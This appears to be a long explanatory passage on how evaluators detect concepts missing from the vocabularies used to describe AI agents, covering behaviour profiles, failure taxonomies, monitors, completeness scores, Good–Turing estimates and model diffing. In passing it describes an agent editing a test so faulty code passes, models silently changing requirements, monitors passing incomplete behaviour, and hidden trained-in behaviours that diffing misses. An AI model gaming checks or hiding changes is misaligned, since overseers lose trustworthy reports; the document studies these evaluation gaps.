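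The researchers then profiled 18 models on 86 further tasks. When a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions and offered an alternative. Models from Qwen and Google more often left an assumption unstated or changed a requirement without clearly saying so. These differences persisted when the researchers built profiles from separate sets of tasks. When at least two of three human raters agreed, the judge used for these profiles matched them in 83.5 percent of cases.

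Asking the models about themselves was a poor substitute. Their own accounts matched their most common behavior on only about half of the axes.

### What "N/A" can hide

Each proposed axis came with a rule for when to answer "not applicable" (N/A). For example, an agent can't show how it handles conflicting requirements if none conflict. Song and colleagues leave the N/A cases out of their chart of five axes and rescale the rest to 100 percent.

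Calculating a rate only from the runs that contained a conflict can make very different agents look alike. Each model completed 258 runs. Suppose one model met a conflict in 200 of them and explained it in 180, while another met a conflict in only 20 and explained it in 18. Both would have a rate of 90 percent. The second model may have avoided most conflicts by asking good questions early, which is a useful habit, but this axis would show it only as a large number of missing cases.

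When an agent does something that none of the labels fit, a judge has to choose the closest label or mark the axis N/A. The N/A count may therefore include both situations that never arose and behavior that the codebook can't describe. Evaluators could separate the two by adding a label for "something else happened" and reading the runs that receive it.

### Ten ways for an agent to fail

A list of failures has a similar problem. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort agents' mistakes into ten types, based on records of failed runs and earlier lists:

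| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context; insufficient context; overlooked context; not following instructions |
| Control of the task | Not stopping; stopping too early; repeating steps |
| Action | Action doesn't match the reasoning; tool used incorrectly; error while running a tool |

The program AgentScope turns an agent's record into a graph of steps and has a language model check it for each type of failure. It then picks the failure that best explains the bad result. On existing collections of failures, it found the responsible step in 22 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the collection and the language model.

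Those collections don't label the type of failure, so Bi and colleagues made their own by inserting failures of the ten types into successful runs. The labels are reliable because the researchers know what they inserted, but the test can't include failures outside those ten types. A high score would therefore show that AgentScope recognises the failures on its list, but it wouldn't show whether the list is complete.

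An agent might edit a test so that its faulty program passes. If its instructions prohibited this, "not following instructions" would be true but would miss the deception. If they didn't, none of the ten types would fit well. AgentHabit can cover more ways of working that are neither right nor wrong, and the failure list gives more precise help with repairs, but either might lack a label for this agent.

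### When the correct term is missing

One test for AI agents, based on fruit fly research, includes a version in which the list of terms lacks the right one. Experts summarise findings about the fly's genes in a database called FlyBase. They describe each gene's function with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that ranges from broad terms to narrow ones.

*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 genes. For each gene, the agents received its name, a short description, the vocabulary and 16,898 scientific papers. They had to find the right terms for the gene and rank them by confidence. For each correct term, the agents got full credit if it was among their top 30 answers, and partial credit for the closest related term if it wasn't. Recall is the average credit.

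In one version of the task, the researchers hid some of the narrowest terms, choosing ones that appeared in only one paper. This imitates a discovery that the vocabulary doesn't cover yet.

A scoring rule that gives partial credit for related terms can conceal such a gap. Suppose the hidden term is "mushroom body development", which refers to part of the fly's brain. An agent could answer "brain development", which is true but vaguer, or "central complex development", which refers to a different part of the brain and may be false. Both answers can earn partial credit and look like ordinary entries in the database, but a biologist searching for genes that affect the mushroom body would find neither entry.

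When an agent substitutes another term for a missing one, it therefore records an ill-fitting word instead of showing the gap. A blank entry or a note of "no suitable term" would be more useful to the people who maintain the vocabulary, but such a rule would give a lower score to an agent that left a blank. The experiment is also a fairly mild test, because the broader terms above a hidden narrow term are still available. Agents might handle an ability quite differently if no term on the list came close to describing it.

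### A monitor that accepts an unfinished task

A missing term can also affect a program that checks an agent while it works. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) describes a system that follows instructions in the game Minecraft, such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night". A language model picks the relevant terms from a list of 1,429 actions, objects and events. The system uses those terms to learn a finite automaton, a kind of flowchart that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others.

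Fixed lists of categories work well when their terms are suitable. CEDAR found a diamond and slept at night in all five test runs. Two other agents, each tested with and without an added rule about sleeping, never did both in the same run.

The language model can't add a term that the game's interface doesn't support. An instruction not to frighten the villagers would be impossible to represent if nothing in the interface recorded fear. The model may also fail to pick an available term. If it left out "night", the flowchart could represent only the part about diamonds.

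CEDAR tests its flowchart by running it, and can add terms and start again if the result is clearly wrong. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the incomplete behavior may pass this test. A test that checked only for a diamond would pass an agent that had stayed up all night. CEDAR can prove that a combined flowchart obeys both of the flowcharts it came from, but this doesn't prove that either one captures the whole instruction.

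*From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean, 2026) builds monitors for real robots from images of successful runs. A model that takes images as input describes each step using a fixed set of predicates, and a language model summarises the descriptions. The summaries were generally very similar to ones the researchers treated as correct, but overall similarity can remain high when an important condition is missing. For example, a monitor with no predicate for whether a cup is full could fail to flag a movement that spills the coffee.

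### Can a language model supply the categories?

One alternative to a preset list is to look for statistical patterns in many models' test scores. The ADeLe Team points out that different studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities this way. These methods rely on differences between models, so they miss any ability that nearly all the models have or nearly all lack. For much the same reason, O\*NET's skills omit what nearly all adults can do.

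*Automated Capability Discovery* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) takes a more open-ended approach, in which one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another model or for itself. The scientist writes each task and a way to score it, tries it on the model being tested, and uses the results to come up with new tasks. The system keeps tasks that seem different from those it already has. It produced thousands of tasks, far more than a small team could write by hand, and people largely agreed with its scoring.

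Other tools start from records of what AI systems have done. Anthropic's Clio (2024) has a language model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and then has a language model name each group. Nobody has to choose the groups beforehand, so an unexpected use can get a group of its own.

Both approaches can find things that a preset list would miss. English often has words for what one evaluator's list leaves out. The capability-discovery algorithm in the Zelda game could never have added "has the key" to its user's predicates, but a language model could easily suggest it. A language model can also combine familiar words into a category that nobody had thought of.

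Clio and models that invent tasks are less likely to find a difference that English has no convenient word for. Clio compares summaries of conversations, so it cannot distinguish two conversations with the same summary. Replies from the owl-loving teacher model and from a neutral one would both be summarised as continuing a list of numbers. A model that invents tasks can find an ability only if it produces a task in which that ability matters and writes a test that can detect it. It learned what counts as an interesting task largely from human writing.

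Checking the categories can make them even more conventional. Song and colleagues let language models propose axes freely, but people then reviewed the list, and judges had to be able to apply it consistently. These requirements are sensible for a codebook that people will use, but they favour categories that the reviewers already understand. A real but unfamiliar difference could be among the hundreds of proposals that didn't make the final list.

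## Comparing the ways to detect a missing concept

An evaluator who suspects that a list is missing a category needs to check it against something outside the list. This can be a more detailed record, such as the simulator state behind a description, or an outcome that the list should predict, such as whether an action succeeds. Most of the methods in the earlier cases suit one kind of system, but four others apply more generally: comparing paired states, scoring completeness, estimating how often new types of behavior will appear, and having a language model describe differences.

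### Paired states

The most direct evidence of a missing condition is a pair of states that share a description but lead to different results. To rule out luck, a tester restores each state several times and reruns the agent each time.

Suppose the two states are really equivalent, and the agent succeeds half the time in both. (This success rate produces the most false alarms.) A perfect split, with only successes from one state and only failures from the other, then becomes rare quite quickly:

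| Runs from each state | Chance of a perfect split | Expected number among 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.002 |

Five runs from each state are enough to check one suspicious pair, but a search through thousands of pairs will turn up some perfect splits by luck. The tester should run those pairs again and judge them only by the new results. Smaller differences need far more runs. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time from one state and 50 percent from the other, a tester needs about 40 runs from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few agent evaluations use that many, though *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of a single task for every pairing it compared.

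In a more typical case, *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. It may not be fully reliable even on the 15, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of success would pass five times in a row about a third of the time.

Repeated runs also show how much variation a missing concept could explain. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 78 percent of the variation in one agent's results on 87 tasks came from differences between tasks, and 22 percent from differences between runs of the same task. Much of the 78 percent probably reflects things that any description would include, such as the kind of task, so the tester still has to compare tasks with matching descriptions. The 22 percent may not be due to chance. The agent's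 results varied between runs on 25 percent of the 87 tasks, but on 46 percent of 50 tasks drawn from them for a second round with the same settings. Either the 50 were unusual or some unrecorded condition had changed. Testers can guard against such changes by alternating between the two states instead of finishing all the runs in one before starting the other.

The tester also has to restore the agent's memory, or a difference in what it remembers may be mistaken for a difference in the world. Restoring both the memory and the surroundings is easy in a simulator but nearly impossible in a real kitchen.

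SkillWrapper uses a looser version of the test. It compares a success and a failure of the same skill, but their descriptions needn't fully match, so its vocabulary may already have a word for the difference. Yang and colleagues assume that a skill always has the same result from the same state, so the system doesn't repeat runs. It checks each proposed predicate against all the recorded runs and keeps it only if it scores above a threshold.

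An agent's actions are worth comparing as well as its success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes the same actions, in the same order and at a similar cost. If two states have the same description but an agent reliably takes a different route from each, it is responding to something the description omits, even if it always succeeds.

Someone with a guess about the missing fact can test it on many pairs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that an agent solves consistently in one setting but not in the other. Suppose that turning the handle outward changes the result for ten mugs, nine for the better and one for the worse. If the handle's direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time.

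Paired states can't reveal that a short description is missing, since no such pair exists in cases like the stairwell light.

### Completeness scores

A completeness score compares predictions based on the vocabulary with predictions based on everything available. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a trained classifier:

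completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of full model − accuracy of random guessing)

A score of 0 means the concepts predict no better than guessing, and 1 means they predict as well as the full model. To measure the accuracy from concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from the concept scores, then run the rest of the classifier on the result to get a prediction.

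The 40 concepts for PartImageNet make a good example. Their true values allow an accuracy of about 12 percent, an ordinary classifier reaches 77 percent, and random guessing among 158 categories is right about 0.6 percent of the time:

(12 − 0.6) / (77 − 0.6) ≈ 0.15

The soft bottlenecks, which leak extra information through their concept scores, would get between 0.92 and 0.97 with the same 40 names. Using the formula to judge a vocabulary therefore requires restricting each concept to what its name means, usually a plain yes or no. Saralajew and colleagues split the leak into two parts by training simple classifiers on a model's exact concept scores and on the rounded ones. The gap in accuracy between the two classifiers reflects information hidden in the scores. If the model is more accurate than the classifier trained on exact scores, some information may also be bypassing the concepts.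 For a standard bottleneck trained on species-level labels, this second gap was 3.6 percentage points.

A score near zero doesn't mean that most of the concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues show this with exclusive-or. Any five of the six stairwell switches together score 0, and all six score 1. To divide the credit among the concepts, they average what each one adds across every possible order of adding them, which gives each switch one-sixth.

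For a network that judged film reviews with 90 percent accuracy, four automatically discovered concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to about 89 percent accuracy. The phrases closest to one concept often contained "worst" and "awful", and those closest to another contained "excellent" and "perfectly". But Yeh and colleagues warn that if a high-scoring set makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on things that are hard to explain. The score also can't detect an ill-fitting word, because a concept's name doesn't affect how well it predicts.

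The formula also compares only totals, and two predictors that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 20 percent of inputs. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, compare individual predictions instead. In models that combine named concepts with an unnamed extra channel, they replace the channel's content with something unrelated to the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. If it stays the same for 600 of 1,000 test images, the score is 60 percent, plus or minus about 4 points.

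A low score of this kind can be a false alarm. Debot and Marra give the example of a model that has both concepts needed for an exclusive-or but can only combine them in a weighted sum. A weighted sum can't compute exclusive-or, so the model will rely on its extra channel even though no concept is missing.

In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) offer a way to distinguish a weak rule from missing information. They studied economic theories, but the idea is easy to apply elsewhere. They build a lookup table that gives, for each combination of recorded features, the best single prediction for the cases with that combination. With enough data, no rule based on those features can predict better than this table.

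Suppose a robot lifts the mug in 40 of 50 attempts from the table and 20 of 50 from the cupboard. The best prediction from location is success at the table and failure at the cupboard, which is right 70 times out of 100. Whether a better vocabulary would help depends on why the other 30 predictions were wrong:

| Case | Simple rule | Lookup table of recorded facts | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
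| Stairwell light, predicted from one switch | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Mug whose handle direction decides the result | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Mug that slips at random | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A gap between the simple rule and the lookup table means the facts are on record but the rule doesn't combine them well, while a gap between the lookup table and the full state means a fact is missing. Yeh and colleagues' formula, with a coin toss as the baseline, gives location a score of 0.4 in the second row and 1 in the third, where the full state adds no further information.

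Fudenberg and colleagues measure what share of the lookup table's improvement over a naive guess each theory achieves. A leading theory of how people value lotteries scored 95 percent, so economists would need new features to do much better. The best theory they tested of how people imitate random sequences scored 24 percent, so a better theory could predict much more accurately with the existing features.

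The lookup table is practical only for short lists. For example, the 18 scales used to rate test questions have six levels each, which allows about 100 trillion combinations, but the researchers had only 16,108 questions. For long lists, a tester has to train a flexible model and hope it comes close to the best possible prediction.

Some measures with similar names test something else. Alshami and colleagues test "output completeness" by tracking a model's performance as they remove its concepts in order of usefulness and then restore them one by one. The resulting curves show how few of its concepts the model needs, but the test covers only listed concepts, so it can't show what an unlisted one would have added.

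Information can also be present in a model without affecting its decisions. In *Measuring What Matters*, researchers classified pictures of robots using a list of concepts that they knew lacked foot shape. In one type of model, a probe could recover the shape of unfamiliar feet from the internal activity with 99 percent accuracy, but the model made little use of that information.

Researchers could test any detector of missing concepts by deleting a concept they know matters and checking whether the detector flags the gap. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) creates such gaps by shortening concept lists, in one case from 85 animal concepts to 9.

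### Good–Turing estimates

An evaluator who sorts an agent's behavior into types may want to know how many types are still to come. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the types that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 episodes include 30 such types, then:

share of future episodes with a new type ≈ 30 / 1,000 = 3%

The reason is that if any one of the 1,000 episodes had come last, its type would have been new only if no other episode shared it. This is true of 30 episodes, so a last episode picked at random would have had a 3 percent chance of being of a new type. The next episode should have about the same chance.

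The estimate doesn't require guessing how many types exist, but it assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the same conditions. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation of its margin of error gives a range of about 1.5 to 4.5 percent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a much looser bound that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 episodes, this bound allows up to a 5 percent chance that the true share is 5.5 points above its expected value.

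Small samples make the estimate unstable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe a language model that answered a question about oil producers 15 times. It gave six different answers, three of them only once, so the estimate is 3 out of 15, or 20 percent. If one of those three had repeated a common answer instead, the estimate would have been 13 percent. They compare the 20 percent with a true value of 21 percent, but they partly assumed that value by adding 21 imaginary unseen answers with a 1 percent chance each. Their correction for small samples moves the estimate only to 20.4 percent.

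Predicting far beyond the data is riskier still. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to name theorems and diseases, then used a smoothed version of the method to estimate how many each model would name if it gave 100 times as many further answers. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189. When Li and colleagues also counted laws, formulas and similar items, the estimate rose to 2,410.

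Some of the estimated totals are impossible. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the estimates were 515 theorems but only 478 items on the wider list, which includes every theorem. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 on theorems and Mistral 7B on diseases have the same problem. The 3 percent figure in the first example is much more reliable because it concerns only the next episode.

A more basic limitation of Good–Turing estimates as a test of a vocabulary is that they count only types the evaluator can tell apart. If the evaluator merges all labels into "succeeded" and "failed", no type appears just once and the estimate falls to zero. If every episode gets its own label, the estimate is 100 percent. The crudest vocabulary therefore looks the most complete, and the estimates never reveal aliasing.

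With text, even the choice of types is unclear. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that people who compare language-model outputs have no agreed units of comparison. One participant wondered whether stories with different plots counted as similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

If evaluators write new labels as they read, they can still use the estimate to predict how often they will need another one and to help decide when to stop reading.

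### Describing differences in English

A language model can compare two sets of outputs without a list of categories. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines the task as finding a statement that is more often true of texts in one set than in the other, such as "is military-related". *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds a goal, such as understanding a drug's side effects. The system proposes statements from one half of the texts, leaving the other half available to check them. A typical result is "mentions feelings of paranoia", which an evaluator can use directly as a new predicate.

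Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods of finding differences between two language models. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model lists the differences between the two replies to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one model than for the other.

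The researchers checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the difference appears, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model when it does appear. The two need separate scores because a rare difference can be perfectly reliable. For example, the harmful advice from one model, which had been trained on risky financial advice, appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4 percent) but identified the model with 100 percent accuracy.

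Both methods found that behavior, but only the first detected that the trained model's replies were far shorter (68 tokens on average, compared with 496). Both also found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of replies, up from 0.7 percent. The first method described this change as using tables to organise information, while the second reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both descriptions are true, but most readers would find the first more useful.

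The researchers had trained another model to assume that the user is a woman, but neither method found this. Few of the prompts called for a reply that would reveal the assumption, and the model never stated it. The methods instead reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional breakdowns, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues point out that their scores measure only the differences a method proposes, not the ones it misses.

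A classifier could help with some of those. To measure how complete the English descriptions are, an evaluator could train a classifier to tell the two models apart from their raw replies and compare its accuracy with the accuracy achieved using the descriptions. If the classifier did much better, the descriptions would be missing something, perhaps a pattern with no convenient name. The classifier would not have exposed the assumption about women, though, because the replies didn't contain it.

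### The methods side by side

The table below includes the methods from the earlier cases. An "alarm" means only that something is missing. A "direction" is a clue to what is missing, such as a contrasting pair of states or a pattern in a network's activity. A "name" is a term that people can use.

| Method | Access needed | Gaps it can reveal | Likely false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
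| Paired states | Full states that a tester can restore | Missing condition; ill-fitting word; no visible effect, if a later result depends on it | Luck; differences in the agent's memory | Direction |
| Completeness scores | Full record and outcomes | Missing condition; no short description, with a lookup table | Weak rules; too little data | Alarm |
| Good–Turing estimates | Labelled episodes | None of the four directly; only how often new types will appear | Small samples; overly fine labels | Alarm |
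| Describing differences | Two sets of outputs | No visible effect; ill-fitting word | Side effects of training; chance patterns | Name |
| Eliminating possible preconditions | Simulator and concept classifiers | Missing condition | "Either-or" conditions; classifier errors | Alarm |
| Corrections that no feature explains | A person who corrects the robot | No visible effect | Clumsy corrections | Alarm |
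| Inventing predicates from recorded facts | Labelled examples | No short description | Limits on the learner's rules | Direction |
| Inventing predicates from measurements or images | Sensor data from trial runs | Missing condition; no short description | Noise; limits on the planner's rules | Direction, or a name from a language model |
| Concept frustration | Network activity and known concepts | Missing condition | Concepts that are merely correlated | Direction |
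| Probes for named concepts | Network activity and labelled inputs | Ill-fitting word | Probes that are too simple | Alarm |
| Comparing chosen and rejected moves | Network activity and search results | No short description | Chance patterns; unusual positions | Direction |
| Similarity between networks | Activity of two networks | Broad ontology mismatch | Network size; different layouts | Alarm |
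| Comparing students' weight changes | Weights of several trained models | No visible effect | A result even when no trait exists | Direction |
| Sparse autoencoders | Network activity | No visible effect; no short description | Convincing labels for random features | Direction with a tentative name |
| Sorting prediction errors | Results for each question | Missing condition | Memorised answers | Alarm |
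| Tasks or groups proposed by a language model | A model to test, or records of its use | No visible effect | Trivial variations | Name |

Names for missing concepts come almost entirely from language models, which favour concepts that English already has. The methods that don't depend on English mostly return a warning that something is missing, or a direction, which someone then has to interpret. An evaluator might start with a completeness score, because it covers everything on record, and then look for paired states among the cases that the vocabulary predicts badly. A person or a language model could then try to name what separates each pair. Even if no stage found a gap, that would not prove that the vocabulary is complete, and no general test can prove this for the richer languages of logic learners.

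### A test with mice and drugs

A new vocabulary may be larger than the old one without being better, so researchers need a fair way to compare them. In a 2020 study from the Datta Lab, a neuroscience group at Harvard Medical School, Alex Wiltschko, Tatsuya Tsukahara and others made such a comparison. They gave mice different drugs and tested which description of the animals' behavior best identified the drug.

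The study used 673 mice. Each got a single injection of saline or one of 15 drugs, including antidepressants, antipsychotics and stimulants, at various doses. The researchers then filmed each mouse from above for 20 minutes in an empty round arena, with a camera that measures depth.

The researchers summarised each recording in two ways. The traditional summary gave the distribution of the mouse's position, speed, length and height. The other used Motion Sequencing (MoSeq), a program that searches the video for short, recurring movements without a preset list or number of them. It found about 90, which the researchers call syllables, lasting 0.4 seconds on average. The MoSeq summary recorded how often each mouse used each syllable.

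A simple classifier then had to identify the treatment from one summary at a time. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls both when it misses mice that got a drug and when it names that drug for mice that didn't:

| Description | F1 score |
|---|---|
| MoSeq syllables from the depth video | 0.62 |
| MoSeq syllables from the traditional measurements | 0.49 |
| Traditional summary | 0.40 |
| Speed alone | 0.18 |
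| Position alone | 0.14 |
| MoSeq syllables with shuffled drug labels | 0.05 |

MoSeq did better for 14 of the 16 treatments. It was also better at identifying the class of drug (0.65 against 0.42), so its syllables captured similarities between drugs as well as differences.

The second row helps explain the advantage. Applying MoSeq to the traditional measurements raised the score by 0.09, which suggests that the traditional summary left out useful information about how movements unfold over time. Using the more detailed video added another 0.13. Adding measurements such as acceleration and body angle to the traditional summary did not bring it up to MoSeq's level.

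The older terms could miss the difference between the antipsychotics haloperidol and clozapine. Both slow mice down, but haloperidol causes rigid immobility and clozapine causes sedation. MoSeq could distinguish these drugs even in mice that moved at similar speeds.

This is strong evidence that the learned vocabulary was better for this purpose. The researchers had not designed MoSeq to tell drugs apart, and they knew which drug each mouse had received without relying on either description. But the test could not show the value of a distinction that none of the drugs affected. MoSeq also did not name the syllables, so people had to watch examples before they could call them darts, rears or pauses.

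The comparison of habit lists for AI agents used a similar criterion, measuring how well each list could be used to distinguish two models. A closer equivalent would be to train copies of one agent differently and test which vocabulary works best for identifying each copy's training from its behavior.

### Abilities that leave no record

Each mouse was alone in the arena, so MoSeq could not have found a syllable for fighting, however long the researchers studied the video. Every method in the table would likewise miss an ability that the agent has never used, because each method needs either a record with more detail than the description or an outcome to compare with the description's predictions, and an unused ability produces neither.

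If nobody has ever asked two household robots to carry a mug up a ladder, their records may be identical, including every camera image, even though only one of them can do it. Any analysis of those records must then give the same answer for both robots.

Looking inside the agents may help, because their weights could differ even if their behavior has never differed. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed its assumption about women. But a sparse autoencoder learns only from activity that some input has produced. Comparing students' weights can reveal a hidden ability, but amplifying that ability to interpret it in effect makes the model use it.

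More testing under the same conditions helps only a little. If a behavior hasn't appeared in 1,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such runs. This bound applies only to the conditions tested. If a model answers in French only when a prompt contains a female name, a tester could run a million prompts without names and never see the behavior.

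Testing every condition is impossible, because a robot with 20 skills has 400 possible sequences of two skills and 8,000 of three. SkillWrapper helps by favoring rarely tried pairs, but it gets its candidate sequences by prompting an AI model with the robot's skills and the predicates it has so far. If none of those predicates mentions the direction of a mug's handle, the robot will try different directions only by accident.
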